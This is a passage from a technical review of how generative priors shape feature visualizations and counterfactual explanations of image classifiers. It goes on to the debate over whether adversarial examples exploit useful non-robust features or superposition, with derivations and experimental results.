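Neuroscientists have used the same kind of generator to find images that excite cells in monkeys' brains. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared one such generator with a very different one at the same recording sites, which gives an unusually direct view of what each contributes.

Wang and Ponce's texture generator, DeePSim, reconstructs images from CaffeNet activations, as in the 2016 work. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, an earlier monkey study, notes that DeePSim can produce pictures that resemble no object when given codes unlike those in its training. Their other generator, BigGAN, has a code of only 256 numbers and produces photorealistic images centred on an object. When Wang and Ponce used both to reconstruct random photographs, DeePSim's reconstructions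 were much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the target was. The reassuring results of 2016 may thus be partly due to an unusually flexible generator.

Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so the search used trial and error. The monkeys saw images from both generators in mixed order, each for a tenth of a second. The firing rate served as the score, and an evolutionary algorithm used the scores to propose new codes. Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate above its starting level ($p < 0.01$):

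| Area of visual cortex | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the earliest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, intermediate | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex, later | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the texture generator ended with a brown curved surface and the object generator, BigGAN, with a bird-like creature on grass. The two pictures produced statistically indistinguishable firing rates. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second. This suggests that BigGAN supplied the rest of the bird and the grass, though anyone who saw only its picture would probably call the site a bird detector.

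The averages over all sites show the same pattern, though weakly. Wang and Ponce mapped which regions of the images predicted the firing rate. Maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. The overall similarity was 0.414 for the paired images and 0.397 for mismatched pairs. The difference is statistically significant, but shared patterns are much easier to see in selected examples than in these figures.

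Wang and Ponce also ran both generators on units in artificial image classifiers. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer tested, even for the final class outputs, so the more realistic generator missed stronger stimuli. This does not prove that the units prefer texture, because DeePSim's code is 16 times as long as the other generator's, and a generator built from CaffeNet's activations may suit such networks better.

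Running two generators is still a useful check, because content that appears with only one of them probably comes from that generator. Agreement between them is harder to interpret, since both were trained on ImageNet and may share biases. The check also misses any pattern that neither generator can produce.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models can draw a wider range of scenes than these GANs, and they take their instructions from a written prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for the prompt. A text encoder normally converts each word of a prompt into a vector. DiffExplainer replaces one or more of these vectors with free numbers, called a soft prompt, and adjusts them by gradient ascent:

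$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z \big[ s(G(z,t)) \big].$$

Here $t$ is the prompt and $z$ is the random noise the diffusion model starts from. Drawing new noise at every optimization step prevents the prompt from working with only one noise sample. The gradient has to pass back through the whole denoising process, so DiffExplainer uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

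For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the soft prompt moved towards "flower", and the pictures showed flowers without a bee, whereas the 2016 GAN method kept producing bees. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the GAN hid CaffeNet's reliance on context because it could produce only the kinds of image it had learned from. This is plausible, and a flower picture that CaffeNet classifies as "bee" does show that flowers can be enough for that label. But determining whether CaffeNet responds more to flowers or to bees requires comparing the activations, not just looking at the pictures.

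The same team also ran a more convincing test, one with a known answer. They trained a classifier to guess people's ages from face photographs in which each age range contained only one ethnic group. DiffExplainer's pictures clearly showed the planted association between age and ethnicity, although this bias was conspicuous and easy for a diffusion model to draw.

Results on natural classifiers are more mixed. In the Salient ImageNet dataset, people labelled the five most important features of each class as core to the object or spurious, such as rocks in photographs of marmots. For animal classes whose features were all core or all spurious, DiffExplainer agreed with the labels more than 80% of the time. For classes with both kinds, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly chance level. Pennisi and colleagues blame the quality of the human labels.

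Soft prompts have no exact translation into words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving the soft prompt to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT completes a sentence with real words, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the method uses the gradient of the classifier's response to adjust the soft prompt. This signal was too weak at first, so the method also pulls BERT towards the best words found so far. Another language model then captions 50 of the pictures and writes a report on the classifier's biases.

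Carnemolla and colleagues scored each prompt by generating 100 images from it and counting how many the classifier assigned to the target class. Over 30 ImageNet classes, DEXTER's prompts averaged 75%, compared with 65% for prompts that only named the class. Nearly all the gain came from classes that depend on spurious features, where the score rose from 43% to 63%, so DEXTER had evidently found context that raises the score.

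They also tested whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion affect the result by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score hardly changed, at 77%, so the search recovers from a bad start. But this test cannot show whether Stable Diffusion's own associations shape the pictures, because those associations were present in both conditions.

Another test added the most prominent visual cue from each report to a prompt that named the class. The average score rose from 65% to 81%, with gains in 20 classes and losses in three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the score by 17 percentage points. A cue that came only from the generator should not raise the classifier's response, so the test connects most reports to the classifier. But Stable Diffusion also generated the test images, and it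 may add other things it associates with the cue.

One of DEXTER's reports shows how hard it can be to separate a classifier's biases from those of the image generator. The classifier was trained on face photographs in which women were overrepresented among people aged 50 to 59. The report correctly mentioned a predominance of women, but it also mentioned lighter skin and youthful features, which the experimenters had not planted. The face dataset was designed to balance seven demographic groups, so Stable Diffusion may have contributed these traits, but the report attributed them to the classifier.

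*UNBOX* (2026) uses language models instead of gradients. One critiques the prompts tried so far based on the classifier's scores, and a second rewrites them. This works even when the classifier's internals are secret, but it limits the candidates to prompts that a language model proposes.

### The closest distribution to natural images

Zhou and colleagues give a general account of what a generative prior should do. They treat an explanation as a distribution $q$ over images, from which a researcher can draw many examples. The images should excite the unit, so their average activation must be at least some level $m$. They should also be readable, so $q$ should stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

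$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. The closest distribution that meets the requirement is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

Each image's natural probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation. Dividing by $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta \ge 0$ sets the strength of this tilt and is chosen so that the average activation is exactly $m$.

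The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives $\log(q_\beta(x)/p(x)) = \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$. For any other distribution $q$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta).$$

For $q_\beta$ itself, the first term on the right vanishes and the average activation is $m$. Subtracting that case leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_q[s] - m\big).$$

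A KL divergence is never negative, and neither is the last term if $q$ meets the requirement, so no permitted distribution is closer to $p$ than $q_\beta$. This includes the distribution produced by the common practice of keeping only images above some activation threshold, which is never closer to natural images than the tilted distribution with the same average activation.

A small example shows what the formula does with rare patterns. Suppose that ordinary natural images have a total probability of 0.999999 and all produce an activation of 2. A non-natural pattern has the remaining 0.000001 and produces an activation of 10. After tilting, the ratio of the pattern's probability to that of the natural images is

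$$\frac{0.000001 \times e^{10\beta}}{0.999999 \times e^{2\beta}} \approx 10^{-6} \times e^{8\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this ratio is about 0.003, so the pattern makes up about 0.3% of samples and a researcher who looks at a few dozen will probably miss it. At $\beta = 2$ the ratio is about 8.9, the pattern makes up about 90% of samples, and the average activation rises from 2.02 to 9.2. The same unit therefore appears to respond to ordinary images at $\beta = 1$ and to something strange at $\beta = 2$.

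If the pattern's prior probability is zero, it never appears, however large $\beta$ is. Samples then show only natural images, with an activation of 2, and don't reveal the stronger response. Smaller errors in the prior can also make the pattern rare in the samples. If a generator gives the pattern a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a million, the pattern's share at $\beta = 2$ falls from 90% to 0.9%. A generator could hardly learn either probability accurately from data, because ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would contain about one example of a one-in-a-million pattern and almost certainly none of a one-in-a-billion pattern.

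A milder shift of this kind appears in a real feature from DINOv3. In Zhou and colleagues' samples, images with moderate activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. Images with high activations always showed a prominent tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. Sampling at several activation strengths therefore gives a fuller picture of this feature than sampling only at the extremes.

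### Letting the unit steer the generator

The formula says which images to show but not how to produce them. EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model without any text prompt. The model starts from noise. At each step it estimates the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ that the current noisy image $x_i$ will become, and the network under study computes the unit's activation on that estimate. The method then takes the usual denoising step and adds a nudge in the direction

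$$\beta\, \nabla_{x_i}\, s(\hat{x}_0).$$

The nudge stops when the activation exceeds a chosen cap. The method requires no new training for each feature, which matters when a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of them.

The procedure only approximates the tilted distribution. A noisy image could have come from many different clean ones, and the exact nudge is

$$\nabla_{x_i} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_i\big],$$

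where the average runs over all the clean images $x_0$ that could lie behind $x_i$. EnergyDPS evaluates the activation at a single estimate instead. The difference could be large in the example above. The exact average gives the one-in-a-million pattern enormous weight at $\beta = 2$, but an estimate formed early in the process looks almost entirely like ordinary images. Unless the local gradient happens to lead towards the pattern, EnergyDPS may miss it even though the formula makes it dominant.

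### The prompt bottleneck

The same equation shows what a method loses when it steers only by prompts. DiffExplainer and DEXTER can choose only among the distributions that some prompt produces. If none of these equals $q_\beta$, then any prompt distribution $q$ that reaches the required activation must be further from the generator's natural images than $q_\beta$ is, by at least $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$, which is above zero. Zhou and colleagues call this the prompt information bottleneck, and they expect it to matter most for features that are hard to put into words.

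The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, so the size of the loss has to be measured. For feature 9863 of DINOv3, which seems to respond to wing-like patterns, DEXTER's real words reached an activation of only 1.4, evidently because ordinary vocabulary was too narrow for this feature. DiffExplainer's more flexible soft prompt reached 16.5, slightly more than EnergyDPS, but its image was less natural, scoring much lower on automatic measures of image quality.

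The theorem also uses the generator's distribution as the reference for what is natural. It measures what prompts lose relative to that generator, but does not cover patterns the generator cannot produce.

### Object drift

Some methods add a second goal to the search. When Pennisi and colleagues visualized hidden features to find spurious ones, for example, they maximized the feature and the class output together, so that the pictures would also count as examples of the class. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as

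$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)},$$

where $f$ is the added goal and $\eta$ its weight. They tested its effect by using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pull the pictures towards a description of a great white shark. Across four samples the match with the text rose from 4 to 41, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The content of the pictures changed completely. Pulling the samples towards a fixed reference photograph had a similar effect, and the pictures increasingly reproduced the photograph.

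Zhou and colleagues call this object drift, because the picture ends up explaining something other than the feature. They accept an added goal when the question is about a particular class. But the experiment shows that very different pictures can excite the same feature equally, so a high activation does not establish that the recognizable content comes from the feature. The prior can cause the same problem, because $\log p$ acts in the formula just as $\eta f$ does.

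### The comparison on DINOv3

The low clarity rating of MACO's pictures comes from a comparison of three methods on the same 100 DINOv3 features. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method so that its pictures activated each feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. Six raters, four people and two AI models, saw four pictures at a time without being told which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear the shared concept was, from 1 to 4.

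| Method | Average activation | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, though by very different margins. One person gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. A plain average of the four people's scores gives slightly different figures from those in the table (2.02, 1.79 and 2.88), but EnergyDPS still comes first. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS pictures also agreed slightly more closely.

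This is good evidence that EnergyDPS makes more readable pictures at a similar activation, but it does not establish that they are more faithful. The raters judged whether four pictures shared a clear concept, and nobody tested whether that concept predicts the feature's response to new images. A generator that added the same plausible object to all four pictures would also score well.

The automatic quality measures have the same weakness. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other only from 6.78 to 6.74. Both scores were still better than MACO's, which were 0.42 and 4.49. Few of the 100 random features are likely to concern faces, so a good score is weak evidence that a picture shows the right thing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation.

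Another result does suggest that the features contribute something to the pictures. GPT-5.4 rated pictures made with EnergyDPS for 100 features from the sparse autoencoder variant and 100 single neurons. It found a reasonably clear shared concept for 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons. If the diffusion model alone supplied the shared concept, the two figures should be similar. The difference must therefore come from the units, though this doesn't show which details of the pictures come from them.

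Zhou and colleagues concede that the main limitation is that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses. In the example above, that evidence is the pattern with a probability near zero. Readability ratings cannot detect its absence, because the remaining pictures still look fine.

### Filtering the changes that alter a decision

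Counterfactual explanations face the same difficulty. They start from a real photograph and look for a small, realistic change that would change the classifier's answer, for example from "cheetah" to "leopard". Without requiring realism, the search finds adversarial examples, so researchers filter the change.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a diffusion model as the filter. According to *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which extends the method to networks that predict numbers, each step adds a moderate amount of noise to the altered image $x'$ and uses the diffusion model to remove it, giving a cleaned image $F(x')$. The search minimizes the classifier's error for the new label on $F(x')$ instead of on $x'$. Cleaning removes most faint, noise-like patterns, so the search has to change the classifier's answer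 by other means. The result shows one readable change that produces the new label, but the classifier may be far more sensitive to the patterns that the filter removed.

A generative prior can also add changes of its own. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) applied diffusion models to photographs of the retina. When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model to make healthy eyes look diseased, the added lesions were hardly visible. Guidance from the same classifier was enough for the model to remove lesions from diseased eyes. The model's own tendency to draw healthy-looking eyes probably contributed much to this clearer result.

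In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found that a diffusion model alone was not a sufficient filter. Their method adds noise to a photograph, stopping halfway through the diffusion process, then denoises it under a classifier's guidance while penalizing distance from the original. With an ordinary classifier, hardly anything visible changed, so they added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients look more like meaningful parts of objects.

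Their method combines the two gradients. Let $v$ be the direction of the gradient of the classifier they want to explain, and let $w_\perp$ be the direction of the part of the robust classifier's gradient at right angles to $v$. When the angle between the two gradients exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the method moves in the direction

$$u = \cos(\alpha)\, v + \sin(\alpha)\, w_\perp.$$

With the usual limit of 30 degrees, $u$ is about $0.87v + 0.5w_\perp$. Augustin and colleagues justified the method by noting that $u$ lies on the edge of a cone around $v$, so a small step along $u$ still raises the explained classifier's score for the new class. But the $0.5w_\perp$ term comes entirely from the other classifier, and it may produce most of what people can see.

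*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images. The angle was above 60 degrees in 97.73% of cases, so the method applied the combination almost all the time. The paper concludes that the changes cannot be credited to the explained classifier alone.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the test to an untrained classifier with random weights. That classifier never assigned a finished image to the new class, but five trained classifiers used to evaluate the images assigned between 14% and 23% of them to it. Without the robust classifier's contribution, these figures fell to between 0% and 4%, which shows that the meaningful changes had come from the robust classifier.

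Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier does not assign to the new class. This check would reject the images made for the random network, but it would not separate the two contributions for a trained one, because the $v$ term can change the explained classifier's decision while the $w_\perp$ term produces the visible leopard.

Without the robust classifier's contribution, ConvNeXt, an accurate but non-robust classifier, still assigned 83% of the altered images to the new class, down from 95%. The share that the other trained classifiers assigned to that class fell from between 28% and 54% to between 1% and 20%. Most of the changes that altered ConvNeXt's answer therefore contained little that the other networks recognized as the new class, even after a diffusion model had smoothed them.

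## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image with a change that looks like noise but switches a classifier's answer. The change may exploit a defect in that one network, or it may alter a pattern that helps the network classify ordinary photographs. Before 2019, most researchers treated adversarial examples as defects, caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents of the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them alter real patterns in photographs, which networks learn and people do not notice. It also concluded that priors meant to make explanations look natural hide these patterns.

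### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The number could measure, for example, how furry the image is. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

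$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so it helps to predict the label. It is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still helps after an adversary has changed every image in the most harmful way allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

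Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those below a certain size, and the infimum gives the worst case. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second condition for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but small changes can make it point to the wrong class.

For example, imagine images with 10,000 pixels of random noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. In one class every pixel is brighter by 0.02 on average, and in the other, darker by 0.02. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01 within each class, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An adversary can reverse this pattern by shifting every pixel by 0.04, which is tiny compared with the noise.

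Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls a feature of this kind an ensemble, because it combines many weak and fragile features. For any weighted sum of pixels with weights $a$, Goh shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The fraction measures how far a change of size 1 can move the feature, compared with how much the feature varies over the data. In the example, the usefulness is 0.894 and the fraction is 44.7, so with $\epsilon = 0.04$ the result is $0.894 - 1.788 = -0.894$.

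Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust one. Nakkiran (2019) objects in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The definition therefore cannot establish that photographs contain anything interesting that people miss, and experiments are needed to find out.

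### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and with a part of ImageNet that they regrouped into nine broad animal classes. The experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. They assigned a target class to every training photograph. In one version they drew the target at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule that moved each class to the next, so that every cat received the target "deer".
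3. They changed each photograph $x$ slightly, so that the classifier would assign it to its target $t$:
$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t),$$
where $L_C$ is the classifier's error for the label $t$. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, which amounts to a typical change of about 0.009 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They replaced the photograph's label with the target. To a person, the changed photographs looked like the originals with the wrong labels.
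5. They trained a new classifier on the changed photographs and new labels only, then tested it on ordinary, unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-target version, every training picture that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so a network that learned only from the visible animals would have called the test cats deer. The new network made this kind of mistake on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and answered correctly on 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned to recognize deer mainly from faint changes to pictures of cats, and this worked on real photographs of deer.

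The ImageNet scores are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the restricted set. If the test set has equal numbers of photographs from each original class, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. However, the fixed-target training set should not have taught the network to do this, because the dog pictures in that set had a different label.

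As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. With fixed targets, the new classifier gave the correct answer only 5.8% of the time and the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. The effect therefore depends on patterns that an ordinary network responds to and a resistant one mostly does not. The original result also held on a newer test set that was collected separately to resemble CIFAR-10, where classifiers scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

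The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, independently rebuilt the experiment and reproduced the effect. No attempts at replication failed.

### The argument against priors

Ilyas and colleagues argued that priors on explanations "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". Their examples included *Feature Visualization* and earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi. The argument has four premises:

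1. Standard networks rely on predictive patterns that are non-robust.
2. People cannot recognize these patterns.
3. Priors that favour natural-looking images suppress images that express the patterns.
4. An explanation that omits something the network relies on is unfaithful.

If all four premises are true, a natural-looking explanation of a standard network is unfaithful, and researchers who want explanations that are both readable and faithful have to change how they train the network. The 2019 experiments mainly support the premise about reliance.

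### Reliance, leakage and bugs

Models can be expected to rely on such patterns because ordinary training rewards accuracy, regardless of how easily someone could alter a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points. Suppose that each image yields two independent measurements. The first is centred on $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is centred on $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class then scores $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to $-3$ and changes the predicted class, whereas the first would have to fall by more than 5 to do the same. Yet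 the second measurement separates the classes better relative to its spread, and it is fragile only by a standard of size that people chose.

The relabelling experiment may overstate this reliance, because the changes could also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. For example, pushing a picture towards "frog" might make it slightly greener. When the targets are random, the visible content is unrelated to the labels, so even a weak trace helps the new network. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. Trained on the random-target data, it correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak more. Goh compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, although the 2019 table gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for restricted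 ImageNet.

With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the robust features pointed to the wrong class. The lower score of 43.7% is therefore the stronger evidence for useful non-robust features.

Eric Wallace, another participant in the Distill discussion, showed that a new network can also learn from an older network's mistakes on its training photographs, or from its answers to unrelated images. This suggests that the relabelling experiment passes on what the first classifier learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In their example, a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which often gives the right label. They point out that the features would not help on new photographs unless they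 predicted the correct labels there. New networks with different architectures also learn from the relabelled images, so the experiment does not simply copy the first network's weights.

Nakkiran showed, however, that a network can be highly sensitive to patterns that have no such use. The method searches for a change that moves one network towards the target class while ten other networks keep giving the original answer. If $f$ is the network under attack and $f_i$ are the others, it minimizes

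$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where $t$ is the target and $y$ the original label. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images:

| Type of change | Fools the network under attack | Fools a newly trained network | Correct answers after training on the changed images | Shifted answers after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
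| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of change fool the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on Nakkiran's changes learns nothing useful about the true classes. Nakkiran's method gave similar results when the size of the change was limited in another common way. With the standard changes under that limit, however, the new network gave shifted answers more often (40.4%) than correct ones (23.7%), so networks do not always favour non-robust patterns over visible content.

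Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, a task for which a classifier can be both perfect and very hard to fool. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the network was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to reverse almost all its answers. The vulnerability came from overfitting, since the task has no fragile pattern that helps predict the correct label.

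Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist, only to show that fixing them would not remove every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful non-robust features.

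A unit's strong response to a pattern does not establish that the pattern helps the network. The static that excites CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output might contain cues that help the network recognize real peppers, or it might excite the output only because of an accident of the weights, and we cannot tell which from the static alone.

The usefulness of non-robust features also seems to depend on how a network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used another kind of dataset from the 2019 work. To make each image, they altered an unrelated photograph until a standard classifier's late activations matched those for a target photograph. The result had the target's label but mostly looked like the unrelated photograph. They then trained networks on these images in four ways. One used the labels, and the other three used only the images, training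 networks to match different versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise.

To compare training methods, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for images carrying non-robust features and 0.791 for images carrying robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

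The ratio may also be low because training without labels does little to make a network record a faint pattern in a picture dominated by something else. And even if other training methods would not find a shortcut, it is still part of what a label-trained classifier computes, so an explanation of that classifier cannot leave it out. The result does limit how far the 2019 findings extend. Networks trained without labels have their own non-robust features, which transfer just as poorly, so researchers have to measure reliance on such features separately for each kind of network.

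### Why the patterns look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but define them only by the size of the change needed to reverse them. A fragile feature can still be easy to understand. Nakkiran suggests that pushing a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. People would probably not notice such a faint tint, but they would understand it at once if someone pointed it out or strengthened it.

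Other patterns seem harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues generated images from random noise, those made to contain only robust features resembled objects, while those made to contain only non-robust features looked like noise. But the 2019 experiments did not test human observers, so they do not show how many useful non-robust features people would miss under better viewing conditions.

A more recent account suggests that the parts of a noise-like pattern may be familiar even if the whole is not. Networks appear to represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and $h$ is the layer's activation, measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

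$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i.$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary image activates only a few features at once, but an adversary can activate many. If 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the sum, or 0.5 in total. In the image, 100 faint, unrelated patterns added together would look like noise, although people might recognize each pattern by itself.

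Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped at one arrangement in which features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the superposition.

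Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure it indirectly in ResNet18, an ImageNet network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last layer they examined, an ordinary photograph activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and an attacked one activated 351. The account predicts such an increase, but a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also use many features to reconstruct an activation that is unusual for some other reason.

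Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In small networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by gradient steps pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the hidden layer had enough dimensions to keep all the classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

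The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect.

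Gorton and Lewis propose, but did not test, that the relabelling experiment works because attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits, the parts of the network that do useful work. If the changes that push a cat towards "deer" consist of features unrelated to deer, learning to associate them with deer should not help a new network classify real photographs. It could help if the new network develops the same overlaps between features as the first, because the changes would then also activate its representation of a deer. This is possible because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar overlaps.

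If the superposition account is right, the claim that people cannot recognize these patterns is partly wrong. People could recognize the components, but a single image would show them poorly.

### What a prior removes

A smoothness penalty suppresses non-robust features made of fine detail, and there are probably many of these. Goh compared patterns that distinguish trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the finer ones were more fragile and individually less useful, though many weak patterns can add up to a useful one. But a smoothness penalty has no effect on a uniform blue tint, which is perfectly smooth. A hand-written prior may therefore hide some non-robust features but not others.

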